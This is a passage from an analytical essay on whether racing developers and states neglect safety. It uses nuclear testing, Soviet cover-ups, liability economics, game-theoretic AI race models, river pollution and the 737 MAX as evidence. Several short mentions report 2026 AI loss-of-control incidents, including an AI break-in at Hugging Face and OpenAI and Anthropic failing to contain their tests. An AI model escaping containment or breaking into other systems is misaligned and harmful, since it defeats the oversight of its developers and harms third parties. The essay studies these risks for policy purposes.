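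Several other things had changed by 1963. Researchers in St. Louis had found radioactive strontium in American children's baby teeth, and when President Kennedy defended the treaty on television, he spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and both hoped to keep other countries from developing the bomb. They had also learned to test underground, so they gave up little by signing the treaty. Foreign fallout probably mattered most because it made fallout a public issue everywhere, including in the United States.

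The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced the harm from nuclear testing but did not end the arms race. It permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that carries them out. After 1963, the United States tested underground in Nevada with a total explosive yield about 34 times that of its above-ground tests there in the 1950s.

Meyers calculates that the Partial Test Ban Treaty might have saved between 3 and 9.7 million American lives. This assumes that the bombs later tested underground would otherwise have gone off above ground and killed people in proportion to their size. The true number is likely to be much lower because, as Meyers points out, moving underground probably allowed larger tests, and public opposition would probably have ended open-air testing anyway. France and China, which had started testing later, did not sign the treaty.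 France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### Accidents that stay secret

Voters and courts cannot hold anyone responsible for an accident the public never hears about. In October 1960, the Soviet Union was hurrying to test the R-16, a missile that could reach the United States. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's missile forces, wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. On 24 October, technicians were repairing a fully fuelled missile on the launch pad when its second-stage engine fired. Most estimates of the death toll range from about 75 to 125.

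Nedelin was among them. He had been sitting near the missile to show that it was safe to work there. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash and did not admit the disaster until 1989. Engineers launched the next R-16 in February 1961, and missile units had it ready for use by the end of the year.

Secrecy protected the government from its own public but was probably not the main reason the work continued. The leaders knew what had happened and sent Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the Soviet Union, to investigate. They had lost one of their senior commanders and many skilled engineers, so the harm was very local. They carried on because they badly wanted a missile that could reach the United States.

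The role of secrecy is clearer at Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory on 2 April 1979. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Most of the 77 had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory, and livestock died further along the same line.

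Admitting the cause would have exposed a biological weapons programme that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had joined, which gave the government more reason to hide it. The cover-up also kept residents from demanding that the laboratory close. The programme continued until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and in the 1980s it built a large anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mentions that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times.

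Secrecy fails when outsiders can detect an accident themselves. In 1986, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government said anything. An anthrax outbreak in one Soviet city left no such trace abroad. An AI accident confined to a company's own servers may also leave no outside trace, but if the AI breaks into another company's servers, that company has evidence it can publish.

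### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that someone who could not pay for all the harm from an accident has too little reason to prevent it. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so harm beyond the value of its assets makes no difference to it.

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and an accident would do $100 billion of damage, all in the developer's own country. A safety programme costing $300 million would cut the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent.

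- The country's expected loss would fall by 1 percent of $100 billion, which is $1 billion. The programme is worth more than three times its cost.
- The developer's expected loss would fall by 1 percent of $10 billion, which is $100 million. It would be $200 million worse off if it paid for the programme.

The programme would be worth buying only if the developer had assets of at least $30 billion. If the damage rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the developer's decision would stay the same.

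The threshold depends on the law. The example assumes that the developer must pay for any accident, however careful it was. If it had to pay only when it had not run the programme, running it would remove its whole expected bill, which is 2 percent of its assets. The developer would then pay for the programme once it had $15 billion, but with $10 billion it would still take the risk.

A race can further weaken the developer's incentive to prevent accidents. If there is an even chance that a rival's win will bankrupt it, then in half of all cases it will have no assets left to lose in an accident, and the programme saves it only about $50 million. A trailing company may therefore care less about accidents than a leader with the same assets.

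There is good evidence that this affects real companies. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to insure against environmental damage. The rule made it harder for producers to avoid paying for damage by going bankrupt. Small producers' environmental records improved and their output fell, while larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

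The cap on losses matters less if an accident would endanger future profits worth far more than the company's present assets. Officials can also impose losses without winning damages in court, as California did when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits. Governments have no exact equivalent of bankruptcy, but a leader who expects to leave office soon may care as little about later harm as a company does about harm beyond its assets.

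### Risks that racers misjudge

Racers respond to the harm they expect, which may differ greatly from the likely harm. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

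If losing a shuttle cost $5 billion, the engineers would expect accidents to cost an average of $50 million per flight, and the managers only $50,000. The engineers would therefore think a precaution costing $1 million per flight was well worth the money, while the managers would think it far too expensive, even though both groups worked for the agency that would suffer the loss. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer to the truth.

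Such an error is hard to correct when accidents are rare. If the true risk is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without an accident. A racer who thought the risk was zero would then have ten years of apparent proof. Delayed harm makes the error even harder to correct. In Meyers's estimates, the extra deaths peaked four or five years after a county's first heavy fallout, when Truman had already left office. People still dispute how many the tests killed.

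Experts can also be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6,000 kilotons, well under half the actual yield, because they thought one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

The more racers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead by mistake. Suppose that each has a 10 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five racers and 65 percent with ten. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. High local costs would not restrain the most optimistic racer, because it does not expect an accident. If the costs were local, though, its own country would suffer most of the harm from an accident, and the other racers could learn from it.

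Frequent small accidents make this kind of mistake less likely. The Army Air Forces had about 1,170 accidents a month at home during the war, so a commander who thought flying was safe would soon have seen evidence that it wasn't.

### Learning from accidents

Military flying became much safer over the following decades. According to Aircrew Remembered, a website run by enthusiasts, the wartime losses led to large changes in how the Army chose and trained its cadets. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that serious accidents fell from 309 in 1975 to 76 in 1995, and deaths from 285 to 85. Less flying explains only part of this, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety* reports that the rate per 100,000 flying hours also fell over the same period, from about 4.3 to 1.5.

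The improvement seems to have lasted. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety counted 198 deaths in American military aviation outside combat from 2013 to 2018, or about 33 a year. During the war, Army aircraft accidents in the United States alone killed almost 4,000 people a year, although the wartime force was much larger.

Most of the two decades GAO examined fell within the Cold War, so safety can improve while a race continues. But several conditions helped in aviation. Crashes were common and hard to hide from the people in charge, investigators could often find the cause, and the military lost equipment and trained people in each one. Few of these conditions held at Sverdlovsk, and the harm from fallout was much harder to see than a crash.

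These improvements also came after many people had died. Local costs may reduce accidents over decades but do little to prevent the early ones.

### AI developers and states in 2026

Secrecy is the condition with the clearest evidence in 2026, if California is right that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its loss-of-control incidents. The secrecy is only partial, since Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did. Military failures are probably easier to hide.

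Developers can overlook some victims more easily than others. A person hit by a robotaxi is easy to identify and has an obvious complaint, and officials acted quickly after the three car crashes described earlier. People whose mental illness a chatbot worsens are more like victims of fallout, because they are spread over many places and it is hard to show which of them the system harmed.

The limit on what a company can lose probably affects every developer if the accident is large enough, but it does not explain why the incidents of 2026 have cost so little in court. The fines California is seeking from OpenAI could be trivial for a company of its size. For accidents like these, weak penalties matter more than the threat of bankruptcy.

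The evidence on whether high stakes lead developers to disregard harm is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after accidents in the summer, which they would hardly have done if only winning mattered, but the pauses were short. Harm still seems to affect how these companies race, at least when the public knows about it.

Less is known about states, and there is no well-documented case of a government knowingly accepting AI accidents at home to keep ahead of a rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition over AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, but that states could still cut corners on testing if they believed they were in one. Such a belief can persist after the facts behind it have changed. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American nuclear programme, yet the United States tested its first bomb ten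 weeks after Germany surrendered. The paper's warning dates from 2021, however, and is not evidence of what armies are doing in 2026.

Developers and states are both likely to misjudge the risk. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged how well they had contained their tests. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig expects the American military to lose control of some of its new technology and warns that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. He doubts that keeping people involved in decisions will help much, but he thinks armed forces can reduce the damage if they plan for accidents and design systems that recover well from failure. A state could do this for its own protection without waiting for its rivals to agree.

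## Why a disaster shared by all racers may not deter any of them

A state that plans for accidents can limit the damage from its own systems, but a rival's system could also cause a disaster that strikes every racer. In some models of this situation, a worse disaster does not slow the race, while in others it can stop the race altogether. The result depends largely on what a racer expects its rival to do.

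### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability it cannot control and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, so the losers' caution does not reduce the risk.

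The payoffs are:

- A team whose AI works gets 1.
- The other teams then get 1 − e each, where e stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1.
- After a disaster, every team gets 0.

When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ and that no team knows any of them, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth e more than letting a rival win, but only if the AI works, so the expected gain is εse/µ, where s is the team's safety level and the probability that its AI works. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway. With n equally safe teams, it would have won one race in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

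With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If e is 0.5 instead, both teams choose full safety and there are no disasters. With five teams and e = 1, 80 percent of races end in disaster.

Because the payoffs run from 0 for a disaster to 1 for victory, e depends on how bad the disaster is as well as on how much the teams dislike each other. If a team loses 10, compared with winning, when a rival wins and also when there is a disaster, then e is 1. If the disaster meant a loss of 20, e would fall to 0.5, and the two teams in the example would stop taking risks. A shared disaster can therefore deter these teams, as long as it is much worse than losing the race.

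### A loss that cancels out

Tan, who revised his model in May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. His racers do not choose how safe to be, only whether to deploy. Two states are each able to deploy an AI worth V, and V tends to grow over time. Deploying costs I. The system works with probability π, and if it fails, each state suffers a loss of D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

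- For the state that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For the state that waits while its rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first leaves πV − I. A state does better by deploying than by letting its rival deploy whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

For example, suppose deploying costs 8, the system works 80 percent of the time, and a disaster costs each state 100. Deploying first is then better than waiting if the prize is worth more than 10. At a prize of 20, the deploying state expects to gain 16 from the prize, but it also spends 8 on deploying and expects to lose 20 from a possible disaster, so it is 12 worse off on average. The waiting state is 20 worse off. If a disaster cost each state 1,000 instead, the deploying state would expect to lose 192 and the waiting state 200, so deploying would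 still be better by 8.

A state with no rival would deploy only if the prize were at least 35, enough to cover its costs and its own expected loss from a disaster. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region" because a state in it deploys despite expecting a net loss. If D, the loss from a disaster, doubles to 200, the top of the range rises to 60 while the bottom stays at 10. A worse disaster widens the range because it makes deployment more harmful without making it less attractive compared with waiting.

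For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller disaster, such as a market crash or power failure caused by AI, would stop the race. Such an accident might persuade both states that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect their choice. He expects it to help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance through liability.

But an accident can also change what racers believe about π, the system's chance of working. If both states halved their estimate of π from 80 to 40 percent, the bottom of the range would double from 10 to 20, because whoever deployed would be less likely to get the prize. So even in this model, an accident would delay deployment if racers learned from it that the technology often fails, but not if they learned only how much damage a failure can do.

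### Why liability would have to be twice the loss

A liability that only the deploying state pays does not cancel out. If a state had to pay 100 whenever its system failed, the smallest prize for which it would deploy would rise from 10 to 35. A liability of 200 would raise it to 60. A prize of 60 covers the cost of deploying and both states' expected losses, so someone who cared equally about both states would also deploy. The liability of 200 follows Tan's rule that liability should equal twice each racer's loss.

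The liability has to cover the whole harm, including the state's own loss. After an ordinary accident, it would be enough to make the state pay for its rival's loss of 100, since its own loss of 100 already gives it a reason to be careful. Here, its own loss gives it no such reason, because it expects to face the same risk from its rival's system if it waits. If the disaster also struck eight countries outside the race equally hard, the liability would, by the same reasoning, have to be ten times the loss to each country.

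Tan acknowledges that no company or state could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Nobody could collect the money after one that ended civilisation. He proposes that racers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Since the forfeit would be certain, it could be smaller than his formula implies. In the example, losing 40 for sure has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. The deposit would still be enormous for a large enough disaster, and two rival states would need an authority they both obeyed to hold it.

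Sharing the prize would also delay deployment in this model. If the state that waited received about 42 percent of the prize, neither would deploy until it was worth 60. The worse the disaster, the closer the split has to be to equal. But rivals that could agree on a split and trust each other to honor it would not be racing very hard.

### What the rival would do otherwise

A shared disaster affects a racer's choice only if that choice changes how likely the disaster is. Let p be the chance of disaster if the racer deploys, q the chance if it waits, and D the racer's loss from the disaster. The risk of disaster then lowers the expected payoff from deploying, relative to waiting, by (p − q) × D. In Tan's main result, p and q are equal because a state that waits faces a rival that deploys at the same moment with an equally dangerous system.

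Only the rival's actions change in the table, so the racer's own system still has an 80 percent chance of working.

| If the racer waits, its rival | Prize needed to deploy if D is 100 | Prize needed if D is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys a system with an 80 percent chance of working | 10 | 10 |
| Deploys one with a 90 percent chance | 22.5 | 35 |
| Deploys one with a 70 percent chance | Any prize is enough | Any prize is enough |
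| Is equally likely to deploy an 80 percent system or nothing | 22.5 | 35 |
| Never deploys | 35 | 60 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the first. Where the rival is safer or might not deploy, a worse disaster makes the racer more reluctant to deploy. The table is also based on the assumption that a racer gives up the prize for good by waiting. A racer that could still deploy later would need an even larger prize to deploy now.

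The cancellation is thus a special case, and the passage of time alone can end it, because systems in the model become safer as research continues. If the risk halves every year, a rival deploying a year from now would have a 90 percent chance of success, and the second row would apply. Tan gives an example of the last row when he contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more the state gains by waiting.

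In the third row, a racer that believes its rival is more reckless would deploy even for a worthless prize, because it prefers its own 20 percent risk to its rival's 30 percent. This motive grows stronger as the disaster gets worse. Tan finds versions of this argument in how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have justified building advanced AI, but they cannot all be running the safest company. If several racers overrate their own safety, fear of a shared disaster will make them all race faster.

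As in the common case of the two-racer game, expectations about a rival can be self-fulfilling. At a prize of 20, a state that was sure its rival would hold back would hold back too. But if both expect the prize to keep growing, they know that somebody will want to deploy for profit once it passes 35, and each would rather deploy just before the other. Each then has to move before its rival would try to pre-empt it, and this reasoning can bring deployment forward to when the prize is only 10.

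*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, models two countries trying to build an AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either develops it at a normal pace or speeds up. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either country speeds up, each loses c.

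Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25. Speeding up then raises a country's expected winnings by 20, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, speeding up also brings on the cost c, so the country holds back if c is more than 20. In general, mutual restraint is stable if c > (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival has already sped up, the country bears c either way, so it still gains 20 by speeding up, even if c is 1,000.

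In the RAND model, Tan's cancellation therefore occurs only when the other country is already speeding up. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Some racers may think this way, but his reply assumes the behaviour that the prospect of a shared disaster might change.

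Some people have taken the risk of a shared disaster seriously during a race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to submit to the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was no more than about three in a million. Neither position would have made sense if he had been certain that Germany was about to explode a bomb, because a German bomb would have posed the same risk to the atmosphere. His caution made sense because Germany might fail to build one or decide not to. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that Hitler had been troubled by a similar danger.

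### Whether one side's caution lowers the risk

In Polborn's own model, each racer decides how few restrictions to place on its technology, and the most reckless racer's choice determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone. A racer that is more careful than its rival is less likely to win and no safer, so it is always stable for everyone to be as reckless as possible. Outside this model, caution by one side may reduce the danger somewhat, even when a rival is certain to race.

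A more careful outcome can also be stable in Polborn's model, because a racer that drops more restrictions than the others raises the risk to itself. Whether this outcome holds depends on how much the keenest racer wants to win, not on how cautious the others are. If even a slight technical advantage decides the contest, all the racers will drop their restrictions, even if they fear the catastrophe far more than they want the prize.

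Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. With more racers, loosening the restrictions is less likely to change who wins but adds just as much to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that more rivals make the race more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. In their model, a team's corner-cutting is dangerous only if that team wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. So whether fewer frontier developers would make a race safer depends partly on whether the losers' systems can cause a disaster too.

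*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one side's caution does help. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every valuable mental task, or to pause and make it safe. If a state that raced finishes first, the chance of disaster is 15 percent, a figure the paper takes from surveys of experts. The chance is zero if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a disaster.

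For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give the following:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing first by pausing | 50% | 18% |
| Chance of finishing first by racing | 82% | 50% |
| Chance of disaster if the state pauses | 0% | 12% |
| Chance of disaster if the state races | 12% | 15% |
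| Pausing is better if C is above | 1.6 | 8.9 |

If a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, even without trusting each other. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to. A state that worries about extinction might well put the ratio above 8.9, so on these figures self-interest alone could be enough for a moratorium.

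The higher threshold, however, depends on a small difference in risk. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of finishing first with a safe system, which lowers the chance of disaster from 15 to 12 percent. If pausing ruled out finishing first, the risk would be 15 percent either way. The shared loss would cancel out again, and the state would not pause alone, however large C was. A government that stopped all work on superintelligence would be in roughly that position.

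The thresholds also change if one state is ahead. If the leader would finish first 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, a shared disaster deters only the leader, which pauses while the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, and two events from 2023, the summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence strongly suggests that people were worried, but it gives little reason to think that states valued safety more than winning. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

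*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives another reason why a firm might benefit from holding back alone. In its model, the danger grows as technology outruns safety research, and the leading firm's technology sets the level of danger. The leader can therefore reduce the risk by pausing, while a firm that is level with a rival bound to race cannot. If the danger is great enough, the leader does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never will, so constant racing by both firms is no longer stable.

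The limits depend on how profits respond to progress. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and that safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research, and racing is stable.
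- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that slowed to match it would give up much less growth. The firms in this model care only about their profits. They would hold back more readily if they also counted some of the harm to the public.

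### Whether racers can see restraint and respond to it

A racer has more reason to hold back if its rival will notice and do the same. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which each country keeps to the normal pace until it sees the other speed up, and then speeds up for good. Suppose the decisive technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and earnings along the way are the same at either pace. Both countries then keep holding back if the shared cost c is above 2, whereas in the single-round example it had to be above 20.

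The limit is lower because a country that breaks the understanding gets only one round's head start. It has a 10 percent chance of benefiting from it before facing a race in which both countries lose c. The shared loss cancels out once the other side has sped up. This keeps a race going, but it also makes the threat to race believable, which can help prevent a race from starting.

All this depends on how quickly each side can detect a rival's acceleration and respond, since that time is the length of a round. If it were so long that the technology had an even chance of arriving before the response, c would have to be above 10.

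Companies can hide a lot because their most advanced models are often unreleased. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines what happens when a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. With the same values as before, a discount rate of 3 and a risk of 0.9, restraint survives a delay of up to about 0.6 units of time. At a risk of 0.7, it survives only about 0.2. These units do not correspond to months or years, but the results show that restraint can survive longer delays when the technology is more dangerous. Above the upper limit of 1, it survives any delay. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

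Information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, there is no risk if nobody knows how capable anyone is. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. Learning that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to cut corners, and because the teams choose their safety levels only once, neither can reward the other for restraint. Openness is more likely to help if racers can still change course after seeing what others are doing.

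Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while both sides know that neither can deploy soon. But a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own, since it has little left to lose. Monitoring could therefore delay a dangerous deployment for years and still fail in the last few months, unless the loser could expect a share of the prize.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that in September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. At least in public, they evidently believe their rivals' speed can change. But supporting a slowdown is easy until somebody has to slow down first, and companies that let evaluators in are much easier to watch than a foreign government's secret laboratory. The prospect of a shared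 disaster is therefore more likely to restrain companies that can check on each other than states that cannot.

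## How deployers and lawmakers treat harm that lands abroad

A disaster that strikes every racer also hurts the one who causes it, but harm that lands only on foreigners may not. In the two-racer game, moving most of the harm abroad was enough to make both racers go fast. Too few AI accidents are well documented to test whether real governments behave this way, so the best measurements come from river pollution.

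### Pollution near borders

A river carries pollution downstream, so a factory just upstream of a border sends most of its dirty water to the neighbouring country. Economists say a government free rides when it leaves others to bear part of the harm its choices cause.

In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), Hilary Sigman compared water quality in international and domestic rivers, using readings from a United Nations monitoring programme. She concluded that free riding may substantially increase pollution in international rivers. But her estimates change when she allows for differences between countries, so some of the apparent free riding may only reflect which countries have rivers that cross a border.

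The water quality readings may also be biased. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, notes that upstream countries have a reason to report their cleaner water and downstream countries have a reason to report their dirtier water. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2009) found that reporting was uneven even in Europe's coordinated network. Richer and more democratic countries reported more, and countries reported less monitoring in river basins under heavier environmental pressure.

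A study of the United States avoids most of these problems. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the federal government could let a state issue and enforce its own pollution permits, and states gained this power in different years. Sigman (2004), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, used data from 501 monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995 to measure how the water at each station changed when the state upstream took over permitting. An index of water quality fell by about 4 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 7 percent. A federal agency took nearly all the samples, so states had little chance to bias the results.

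States could free ride because the federal government found it hard to take the power back. Arkansas, for example, refused to impose federal limits on its towns' sewage, and the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency thought it unrealistic to take over the programme.

The damage was small, though. Sigman valued it at $17 million for 1983, or about 20 cents per American household, based on what people said they would pay for cleaner rivers. That excludes what downstream states spent on cleaning up. The evidence is also incomplete. If states cut corners near their downstream borders, the water should get worse before it leaves the state, but she found no significant change at stations upstream of a border.

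Sigman could not study what happens when a border moves closer to a station, because American state borders stay fixed. Brazil often divides its counties, so a stretch of river that was in the middle of a county can end up near its edge. The number of counties grew from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) uses almost 6,000 readings from 372 pairs of stations. Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for every kilometre closer the river was to the county's downstream border. At a constant rate, that would add 16 to 34 percent over ten kilometres. Each extra border between two stations added 3 percent. Satellite images of lights at night suggest that counties let more people settle near the river in their downstream parts.

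The main worry about this study is that counties do not split at random. A fast-growing district might break away and also produce more sewage. Lipscomb and Mobarak compared only places that had split, contrasting splits that moved the border much closer to a station with splits that hardly moved it. They did not find the same pattern in the years before each split. Pollution rose less near borders where neighbouring counties could cooperate more easily.

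In China, a national order to reduce pollution seems to have pushed some of it towards provincial borders. In 2001, the central government ordered a 10 percent cut in discharges by 2005 and gave each province its own target. It estimated most discharges from what each factory produced instead of measuring them. Cai, Chen and Gong (2016), in *Polluting thy neighbor*, studied counties along 24 major rivers from 1998 to 2008. They compared industries that pollute water with industries that don't, riverside counties with counties away from the rivers, and the years before the order with the years after. From 2001, the most downstream county in a province had up to 20 percent more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties, and officials there collected pollution fees less strictly. The researchers had no water readings for those years, so the 20 percent refers to industrial activity,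 not to pollution in the rivers.

The government changed the incentives in 2006, when water quality at monitoring stations, including those on provincial borders, began to count towards officials' promotion. The American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015) summarises a study of the change by Kahn, Li and Zhao. Before the change, one measure of organic pollution was about 70 percent higher at border stations than inside provinces. By 2010, it had fallen further at the borders than elsewhere, by about two-fifths of that gap. Levels of mercury and phenol, which are more harmful but did not count towards promotion, did not improve significantly at the borders. Officials also seem to have focused on places where pollution was measured. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*,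 factories just upstream of a monitoring station emitted 57 percent less than factories just downstream of one.

Some American evidence suggests the opposite. Cai and colleagues cite Konisky and Woods, who found that inspectors visited polluting plants more often in counties on state borders than in interior counties.

Dams provide a test that does not depend on where governments put their monitors. A dam can hold back water, silt and fish that people downstream rely on. Olmstead and Sigman (2014), in *Damming the Commons*, mapped 4,594 dams and found more of them in areas upstream of foreign countries. Total reservoir capacity is nearly twice as large in such areas, according to Resources' *Dam construction on international rivers*. A government is more likely to build a dam when part of the harm falls abroad, because that harm counts for less in its decision. Olmstead and Sigman do not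 claim that governments look for places to harm their neighbours.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers are more like the dam builders than the Chinese provinces. A province can put a paper mill next to the border, but a developer does not normally choose where its accidents happen. It chooses how much to spend on making a system safe, and people in many countries then use the same system. A precaution that protects users at home usually protects users abroad too.

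Foreigners get more protection this way when a larger share of the harm falls at home. Suppose a government counts only harm to its own residents, who would suffer a quarter of the expected harm. It will require a precaution only if the total harm prevented is more than four times the precaution's cost. If its residents would suffer a twentieth, the total harm prevented must be more than 20 times the cost. A large country with many users of its own may therefore protect foreigners better than a small country whose developer sells nearly everything abroad.

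Some safety work has to be done country by country, and the river studies apply more closely to this work. A company can test a chatbot thoroughly in English and hardly at all in Vietnamese, or have staff ready for emergencies in some countries and not in others. If companies behave like Chinese officials, they will do less of this work where their own government doesn't monitor it, and will concentrate on whatever that government measures.

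Governments of the countries harmed may also do too little. Meng finds that when water policy is highly decentralised, downstream American states do too little to treat shared rivers because they expect upstream states to deal with the source of the pollution. Countries that rely on foreign AI could make the same mistake by expecting the developer's home government to deal with the risks.

We can infer little about AI from the sizes of these effects. Factories pollute every day, and their neighbours can often see it, whereas the worst AI accidents would be rare. The governments in these studies also weren't racing each other for a large prize. A race would probably increase the neglect of harm abroad, because it makes speed more valuable, but we can't estimate by how much from studies of rivers.

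### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX were software accidents, though not AI accidents, and they followed a race between two companies. Boeing and its European rival Airbus made nearly all of the world's large airliners. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the following month, putting new engines on a design from the 1960s.

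The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. A US congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had played down the software to regulators and left it out of the pilots' manual. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training.

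On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Indonesia and Ethiopia were the deploying jurisdictions, because their airlines put the planes into use. The United States, Boeing's home state, lost eight citizens on the Ethiopian flight but otherwise suffered little of the direct harm.

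Regulators abroad stopped the flights before American regulators did.

| Date | Who grounded the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China and Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 12 March, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still said it saw no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the plane the next day, citing satellite data on the flight path and evidence from the crash site.

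The two days mattered far less than the four and a half months between the crashes. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots what to do if the fault recurred. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

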